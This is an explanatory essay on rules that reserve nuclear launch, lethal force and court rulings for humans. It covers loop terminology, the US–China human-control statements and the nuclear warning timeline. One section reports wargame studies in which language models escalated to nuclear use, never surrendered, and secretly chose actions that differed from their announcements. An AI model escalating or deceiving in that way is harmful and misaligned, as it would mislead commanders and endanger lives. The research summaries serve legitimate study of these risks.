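# Reserving decisions for humans: nuclear launch, lethal force and judicial rulings

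## What it means to reserve a decision for a human

Reserving a decision for a human means adopting a rule or pledge that a person, not an AI system, must make it. Governments, armies, courts and campaigners have proposed this for many kinds of decision. Three have especially high stakes: whether to launch nuclear weapons, whether to use lethal force against a particular target, and how to rule in a court case.

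In 2024 the United States and China stated publicly that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. States have argued for years in Geneva about weapons that pick their own targets, but have not agreed on a treaty. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin limited the weight a judge may give to a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely people like the defendant are to reoffend. The nuclear pledge is usually said to have succeeded while the weapons bans and the court rules stalled. Whether that is right depends on how much of a decision each rule covers, what form the rule takes, and what counts as success.

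### The four steps of a decision

Engineers who study automation divide a decision into steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that a designer can automate separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A slightly different division is more useful for rules about who decides: gathering information, recommending, deciding, and carrying out the decision. It separates proposing an option from choosing it, and many rules that reserve a decision for a human depend on that difference.

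Suppose a bank requires a person to decide every loan application. Software pulls an applicant's income, debts and payment history from several databases, and another program turns these into a score and recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the screen and clicks "refuse". The system then writes the letter, sends it and closes the file. The bank has kept its rule, but the rule covers only the officer's click. Nobody at the bank chose what to look up about this applicant, weighed one debt against another or read the letter before it went out. Software that sorts, scores or recommends while a person formally decides is called decision support, and a rule that reserves only the decision itself allows any amount of it.

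Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that human involvement is too easy a test, because people design and steer nearly every algorithm now in use. He concludes that a right to a human decision has content only if it requires human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified the person concerned.

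Some reservations cover more than the third step. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that a 2024 White House framework barred federal agencies from using AI intended to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing belongs to the first two steps and executing to the fourth, so the framework as written is much broader than a pledge about the decision alone.

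### In, on and out of the loop

The framework refers to the person it protects as a human "in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, and a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already used it to classify systems. It is now one of three related terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's approval or supervision.

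The practical difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised form of an older engineering scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At level five of the scale, the computer chooses an action and "performs it if human approves", so the operator's silence blocks the action. At level six it "performs it unless human disapproves", so silence allows the action. At level eight the computer does everything autonomously.

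A human supervisor's consent to an armed robot's decision may not mean much. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, observed that robots often process decisions in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. A person who nominally supervises such a robot is then effectively out of the loop.

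DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop describing humans as in, on or out of the loop. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates a car to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop if the relevant process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is managing speed and distance. People who write about weapons disagree in the same way. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it, whereas the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person contributes, so an operator who presses "fire"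 whenever a light comes on qualifies as well as one who understands the target.

This seems right as a criticism of the phrase on its own. A rule that names the action needing approval and who must approve it avoids most of the first difficulty, but not the second.

### The ladder of instruments

A reservation can take the form of anything from a remark between two leaders to a treaty. The forms differ in whom they bind and in how easily someone can undo them. From weakest to strongest:

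| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | The leaders who reached it, as a matter of trust | Either side, without telling anyone |
| Published statement | The governments or bodies that issued it, politically but not legally | Any issuer, at some cost in embarrassment |
| Internal directive | The staff of one organisation | The head of that organisation |
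| Guidance | Nobody strictly, though a profession may expect its members to follow it | The body that issued it |
| Court rule or precedent | Judges and parties under that court | The same court, a higher one, or often the legislature |
| Statute | Everyone in the jurisdiction whom it does not exempt | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down |
| Treaty | The states that join | All parties by amendment, or one state for itself by leaving |

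This order is approximate. Guidance ranks above a directive only because it usually addresses a whole profession in public rather than one employer's staff, even though an officer can lose a career for ignoring a directive and a judge may face no penalty for ignoring guidance. A treaty ranks highest because no single government can rewrite it, but many treaties have no court to enforce them, and a domestic law with fines may be more effective. Huq notes that Article 22 is enforceable in court with heavy financial penalties. The same regulation does not apply to criminal and security investigations, so a strong instrument can still miss the cases that worry people most.

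A rule can matter even if the institution that made it can revise it at will. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued such a rule, a directive on autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Heyns praised it as self-regulation amounting to "a form of moratorium", because it blocked the development and fielding of certain weapons unless officials followed set procedures.

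### Agreed, binding, obeyed

A reservation can succeed at three stages. It is agreed, and becomes a commitment, when those who would have to obey it have publicly accepted it. A call for a ban does not meet this test if every state that has the weapon rejects it, even if every other state supports it. A reservation is binding when a breach has legal consequences, or at least when some authority is entitled to enforce it. It is obeyed when, in actual cases, a person makes the decision with enough time, information and freedom to reach a different conclusion from the machine's.

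The stages need not come in that order. A supreme court can bind judges who would never have accepted the rule voluntarily. The 2024 nuclear statement is agreed but not binding. A government can also act in line with a rule it refuses to accept, simply because it does not want the weapon yet. That restraint is little evidence of what the government will do once the weapon is useful. Heyns reported that governments able to build autonomous weapons said they did not envisage using them. He added that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, ruling out attacks because of the consequences they foresaw, but later used them to attack anyway.

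### Why people want a human to decide

One reason to reserve a decision for a human is accountability. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that an autonomous weapon may have no identifiable operator, or may behave so unpredictably that blaming the operator would be unfair. Heyns finds a problem with each of the other candidates for responsibility. Military law holds commanders responsible for crimes they knew or should have known a subordinate was planning, but it is doubtful that a commander would understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that standard. Suing the manufacturer would require victims to bring a case in a foreign country, often without money. Heyns also lists remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance and recording every lethal operation for later review. These would make someone responsible without requiring that person to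 make each decision, so accountability alone supports a weaker requirement than reserving every decision for a human.

Another reason to reserve a decision for a human is the risk of error, especially error that spreads. Asaro compares this risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones average. Armed systems reacting to one another could likewise start or widen a conflict that no political leader had chosen. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article in favour of a ban, lists "operational failures cascading at machine speed" among the military concerns. The flash crash is an analogy, not evidence that such accidents have happened in war. Still, a nuclear exchange would allow no recovery comparable to that of share prices after a crash.

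The argument from dignity applies even if machines make no mistakes. Heyns writes that even if autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and would on average save lives, it might still be inherently wrong to let them determine whom to kill, including enemy soldiers, because a human being ought to make that decision and bear the weight of each death. The parallel claim about courts is that a person facing the state's coercion should be able to put their case to another person. Huq is unconvinced. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses, and he doubts that the law protects participation itself, since most defendants take part through a lawyer.

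Another reason to reserve decisions for humans is to keep power in human hands. Heyns warns that autonomous weapons could help a government suppress demonstrations and domestic enemies, and he repeats the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch likewise expects these weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as in war. The safeguard at stake is that a ruler who wants violence has to persuade many people to take part. Human control alone does not provide that safeguard, because a dictator with an obedient robot army has full control. A rule satisfied by one official's approval therefore does very little to preserve it.

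Different reasons for reserving a decision call for different humans. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person might play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, carrying liability, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and, as a "warm body", keeping a job. Someone who is there to carry liability needs to be named and to sign the decision, while someone who is there to catch errors needs time, information and the authority to reject it. A rule that requires only "a human" doesn't specify which role that person must fill.

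### The case that machines may err less

The main argument against reservation is that the human may do the job worse. In the debate over weapons, its best-known advocate is the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In his counterpoint in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, Arkin (2015) argues that soldiers kill civilians so often that a robot would not have to behave very well to improve on them. He says a robot has no life to protect, can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and need not feel anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to an expected story, which he believes contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin presents these claims as predictions about machines that did not exist when he wrote. He wanted such weapons only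 for narrow missions such as room clearing, alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until research could show the benefit.

Huq cites a study of domestic-violence arraignments by Richard Berk and colleagues, who estimated that the share of repeat offenders among those released could fall from 20 per cent to 10 if a machine forecast replaced the judge's decision. He notes that other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence at all. He also describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a program that located defective water pipes in 2018, and the human choices that replaced it were right far less often. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine one. But his argument covers high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, such as those used in bail decisions. It doesn't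 cover most of what happens at trial, where the question is what caused an event or what the law ought to require.

Arkin and Asaro would both let machines inform and recommend. Arkin welcomes software that would advise soldiers in the field, and Asaro wants research money to go into improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers. They disagree about whether a machine may decide to start lethal force. Arkin would accept this if robots were accurate enough to reduce civilian deaths, and says he is not averse to a ban if they turn out not to be. Asaro would object however accurate they were, because he holds that there is a duty never to delegate the start of lethal force to a machine without a human judgment of its legitimacy "in each and every case".

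## The US–China statements on human control, 2024 and 2026

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The official White House summary of the talks covers drug trafficking, trade, Taiwan and the North Korean troops fighting for Russia. It also includes a short passage on AI, in which the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

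A year earlier, at Woodside in California, Biden and Xi had agreed to work together on AI safety and risk. Talks on AI followed, and each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. Woodside produced no agreement on nuclear launch, as Sullivan pointed out when a reporter asked whether China had changed its position. A reporter also said that China had refused, a few months before Lima, to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute this and said only Beijing could explain its decision. His answers don't show whether Chinese policy changed quickly that autumn or China had objected to something else about the Seoul text.

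### What the Lima sentence covers

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so only the surrounding passage makes clear that the alternative to human control is control by an AI system.

The wording is modest in other ways too. It affirms a need, which is weaker than promising an action. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government had to change anything to comply. The sentence also covers only one of the four steps in a decision, the deciding itself. An AI system could identify an incoming attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one, and a president who then gave the order would still be complying with the Lima wording.

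US policy already went further than the joint text. The White House's 2024 framework on federal agencies' use of AI also protects the human role in the steps before and after a president's nuclear decision. But the framework is an internal rule, so a later president can rewrite it without consulting anyone abroad.

The readout does not define "human control". It does not specify which human must have it, how much time that person must have to think, or whether approving a machine's recommendation is enough. It also gives neither side a way to check what the other is doing, and it attaches no legal consequence to a breach.

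The next sentence of the readout covers all other military uses of AI and is much softer. The leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner". The two governments therefore accepted human control in Lima only for the decision to use nuclear weapons, and recommended prudence for the rest of warfare, including the use of lethal force against a particular target.

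Sullivan made modest claims for the agreement. He told a reporter that he did not believe there was any imminent risk of someone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a slower danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control of the launch decision was a straightforward place to start. He said this kind of agreement belongs to nuclear risk reduction, which consists of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than to arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He called the Lima agreement part of a foundation for risk reduction, but would not predict that anything would follow. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that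 it would carry the agreement forward.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

Over the next two years, the older arrangements for managing nuclear weapons weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on an outcome document. The chair had already cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to a paper launching a project on AI and nuclear risk at Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

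China kept refusing to join talks on cutting arsenals, arguing that it has far fewer weapons than the other two powers. The gap is still wide, but it is closing. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The gap probably helps explain why China could agree on human control of launch. A pledge about who makes the decision doesn't require counting warheads, so a smaller nuclear power gives up nothing by making it.

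The two governments issued written statements on AI in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or any military decision.

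US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on plans for the second round, gave the date of that round as 27 November and placed the preparations within the two countries' existing trade consultations. These officials and this channel seem better suited to a dispute about chips than to nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which states order, use or withhold nuclear weapons.

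### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Bessent, who was in the delegation, told the television channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave another version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported the interview in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

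These formulas cover different things. If a general approves an offensive and armed drones then choose their own targets for a week, Bessent's last version allows it, because a human was involved in launching the operation. His first version, which covers "any" military decision, seems to require a person for each choice of target. Under the middle one, the answer depends on whether a single drone strike is a "major" action. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death") raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every attack. The US administration had not said.

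"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". It describes someone who watches a system and could stop it, and read broadly, it could also describe someone who set the system's parameters a week earlier. The understanding Bessent described covers far more of warfare than the Lima statement but requires a smaller human role.

The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", as printed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The sentence records a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and it concerns AI in general, with no mention of armed forces. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's report was similar and contained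 no specific limit on military systems. The Chinese readout does present greater cooperation on AI as a joint pledge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding about military decisions, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Trump reportedly said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which is vaguer than Bessent's account. The accounts are compatible, but without a text there is no way to tell whether Xi accepted a limit that Chinese officials preferred not to publish or Bessent turned a general exchange about human control into something more definite.

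This matters because an understanding counts as a commitment only if it is publicly accepted. The White House put one specific decision on record by publishing the Lima sentence. For Shenzhen, an American official described a limit on military operations, while a Chinese account described a principle that almost nobody would oppose. The Shenzhen understanding therefore belongs to the lowest-ranked type of instrument.

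Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Without a definition of which decisions must stay with people, Liao said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

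### The declaration with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day for the first three-way summit of the leaders of the United States, China and Russia. This meeting did produce a text, and all three governments published similar versions of it. The text covers reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

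AI is not among the four subjects. The omission is striking because the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers were signing a declaration with a nuclear passage, and two of the three countries had already accepted human control of the launch decision in Lima. Adding Russia would have taken one sentence. It is not clear from the published reports whether anyone proposed it. Russia might have refused, the Trump administration might not have wanted to revive a Biden text, or the drafters may not have thought of it. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, is a party to neither US–China statement.

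The declaration also shows how little a joint text can require. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a hostile line-by-line commentary, notes that the promised dialogue on nuclear risks has no date, venue or agenda.

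### A first step, or a promise that cost nothing

There is a good case that these statements only commit both states to what they were already doing. Sullivan saw no imminent risk of an AI launch decision, and American policy was already stricter than the Lima sentence. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI, which suggests that it may last, but also that he did not expect either side to give anything up for it. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The Lima statement already existed when the centre wrote this, so by "formal" it must mean something firmer than a leaders' statement, and the nuclear pledge has not yet met that standard.

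Compliance with the Lima statement is very weak evidence of commitment if neither country had to change its behaviour to comply. Nobody can point to a system that China or the United States cancelled because of the statement, and a government that had no wish to automate the launch decision in 2024 would act the same way whether or not it took the statement seriously. Their commitment would be tested if automation began to look useful, for instance because one side feared that an attack could kill its leaders before anyone could give an order.

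The case for calling Lima a real first step is mostly diplomatic. Two rivals that could not agree on warhead numbers agreed on a principle, and China accepted it in November after apparently declining to endorse it a few months before. A public statement also makes it harder to change course later. An official in either country who argues against automating some part of the launch decision can now cite the president's own words, and a government that wanted to abandon the principle would have to explain itself to the other side. The idea also came up again under Trump, who had promised nothing about Lima. Two years later, his treasury secretary listed a wider version of it among the main achievements of an Asian trip. Bessent did not present it as a continuation of Lima in his reported remarks, so the two administrations may have separately made a statement that was easy to make.

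The sentence about nuclear war that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen offers a rough historical comparison. Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, issued it jointly in Geneva in 1985. By 1987 they were welcoming an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022, and 52 days later, as Croucher notes, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The same sentence was followed by practical arrangements in the 1980s and a nuclear crisis in 2022, so its wording can't explain the difference.

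The evidence so far fits the sceptical reading of the Lima pledge better on what has changed inside the two countries' nuclear forces, and the hopeful reading somewhat better on what the two governments are willing to discuss. The channel for AI incidents is the kind of practical arrangement that a first step should lead to, and it appears in matching written texts. But it deals with AI in general, and it grew out of talks led by economic officials. Two years after Lima, neither government had published a definition of human control over nuclear use, and Russia had not joined the pledge.

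Perry World House thinks more is possible, and that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than those on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. One standard objection is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to stay relevant. The centre replies that relevance depends on how fast armed forces can absorb new technology, which is slow enough that an agreement made now would apply to capabilities that will still be taking shape for years. Another objection is that private companies build much of the technology and governments do not fully control them. The centre replies that commercial origins also help, because the standards and testing practices for these systems are already partly public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to secret programmes.

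The first reply is persuasive for nuclear forces. The second is more useful for rules about testing software than for a rule about who gives the order to launch, because no public standard for commercial products covers launch authority. Neither government could use public standards to check what the other had installed, so such a pledge would still be hard to verify.

A treaty looks unlikely while Trump is in office. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a position VOA reported alongside his remark in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". Statements between leaders suit that outlook because they need no ratification and create no body to enforce them. Congress could write the nuclear rule into American law on its own, but that would bind only the United States. It would be easier for each government to publish what it understands by a "major"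 military action and by human involvement in one. Comparing their answers would show how much they had agreed in Shenzhen.

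## What a reserved launch decision leaves to machines

In the United States, the decision that the Lima wording reserves for humans belongs to the president alone. In an emergency, making it would take a few minutes, and the process before and after it would rely on machines throughout. The US nuclear command and control network consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

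### From detection to launch

The command-and-control expert Bruce Blair worked out in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) what would happen if Russia fired ballistic missiles at the United States and the president wanted to respond before they landed.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Satellites detect the missiles' heat and transmit the data to warning centres |
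| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Supply the sensor data |
| 4 to 10 | Officers contact the president and advisers; the head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one | Connect the emergency conference |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, perhaps with advisers | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight; computers update the predicted targets |
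| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order; the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity and sends a launch message | Carry the message to submarines, bombers and missile crews |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the message's codes, then target and unlock the missiles | Transmit the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | | Land-based missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence |

The first Russian warheads explode after 27 to 30 minutes. The Lima wording applies to the president's deliberation, which lasts seven minutes at most, and to the order that ends it. The briefing on the threat and the options takes about one minute and comes before ground radars have confirmed the attack.

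Nobody reviews the decision afterwards, and the crews check whether the order is authentic but not whether the attack is real. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, notes that the president cannot cancel the order if the alarm turns out to be false. Blair said in a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A that missiles from a submarine could arrive in 15 minutes. If the warning and briefing still took ten minutes, five minutes would remain to decide, send the order and launch.

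A president does not have to launch on warning. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing only after 35 to 40 minutes, when Russian warheads have already landed. A quick launch therefore matters mainly for the land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos.

AI already has a small part in this network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* mentions that some components of command and control use AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said some nuclear work continued, for instance on cybersecurity.

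### Warnings that frame the choice

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. No satellite or radar had detected an attack. A 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages between command centres. Officers took 32 minutes to end the main alert, longer than the flight time Blair gives for missiles, and meanwhile an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later, when operators already knew about the fault, bomber crews went to their aircraft again because of the same error.

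*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs these events from declassified documents, concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see sensor data that showed no attack but still gave weight to the faulty display. If an AI system had produced that display, a call to NORAD, the headquarters that analyses the warning data, might not have settled whether the warning was real, because the staff there might not have known how the system reached its assessment. However, the officers came to believe that the display was wrong, and they never convened the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

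The standard example of human judgment working well is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's response to a missile warning in 1983. He was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles, so he treated the alarm as false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

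Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but it is doubtful that he personally prevented a war. He did not control any missiles. His centre checked satellite warnings before they went to a higher command, and the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically anyway. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the Soviet side did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had also tracked the missiles. Petrov's rule of thumb could also have failed, since American exercises in the mid-1980s, according to Korobushin, included limited attacks of three to five nuclear strikes on Soviet territory.

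The Petrov case also supports the argument for better machines. A year later, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such events. These measures addressed the cause of the error and did not depend on having the right officer on duty. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US official Chris McGuire calls the slogan of "no AI" in nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" because, he argues, AI will greatly improve early warning and detection. He would reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president.

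More accurate software could improve safety by giving fewer false warnings of attack. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about events their sensors had picked up, none of which was an attack. Roughly, at that rate, software that mistook one such event in a thousand for an attack would give up to two false warnings a year, and software ten times as accurate would give about one every five years. But there has never been a large nuclear attack, so nobody could test how well the software recognised one except in simulation, and officers who rarely saw it fail might stop checking it.

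Some newer projects aim to predict a launch before it happens, which the US military calls "left of launch". *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in the New Republic, cites contracts and commanders' statements to report that these systems are starting to use AI. An earlier warning would give a president more time to think, but it would be harder to confirm because satellites and radar would have no missile to detect. It could also encourage a government to strike first.

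### Advice that ranks the options

A language model could help draft the recommendation that the head of Strategic Command gives the president. Researchers have therefore tested what such models choose in simulated crises.

In an early test, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations in wargames (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

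In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

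| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high. Payne counts every action above a certain point on the scale, and threats of strategic strikes rank above that point, so a model that made such a threat without using any weapon would seem to count too. The last column includes all-out wars that the models didn't choose, because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. This produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, on turns when it had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

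GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. This is worrying because a real launch decision has a very short deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear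 force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on crises, depending on the model. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average rate for threats and use together was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated, which an officer who asked only once could not know. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

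Payne's models seem far more likely to use nuclear weapons than those of Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count nuclear use. Payne reports the share of games in which a model crossed a threshold at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still well below Payne's figures, so the repeated contest between opponents, the deadlines or the scripted roles probably matter too. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression may come from models playing the role they were given.

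A more basic objection is that these simulations leave out real stakes and command procedures. A model loses nothing if a simulated city is destroyed, and it has no superior officer, lawyer or ally to consult. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, and that the models could not ask for more information or negotiate privately.

The point about stakes seems weaker for advice than for decisions, because a model that advised a real commander would have nothing to lose either. The point about procedures is much stronger. Neither study shows what a commander would do with a model's recommendation, or how a model would behave inside a system configured for that job. Neither has a human comparison group, although Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame without nuclear weapons in which models could be more aggressive than national-security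 experts. The studies are good evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, with the country it is advising or for no visible reason, but they can't be used to estimate how likely AI advice is to cause a nuclear war.

### Retaliation arranged in advance

Soviet planners worried that an American attack might kill their leaders before anyone could order a response, so they devised a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Command rockets would take off from hardened silos and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether a person had to start this process.

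Korobushin said in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system without anyone pressing a button, even if every leader was dead and every command centre destroyed. He added that it was switched off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. Nine months later Hines and colleagues interviewed Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. According to Surikov, Marshal Akhromeev rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

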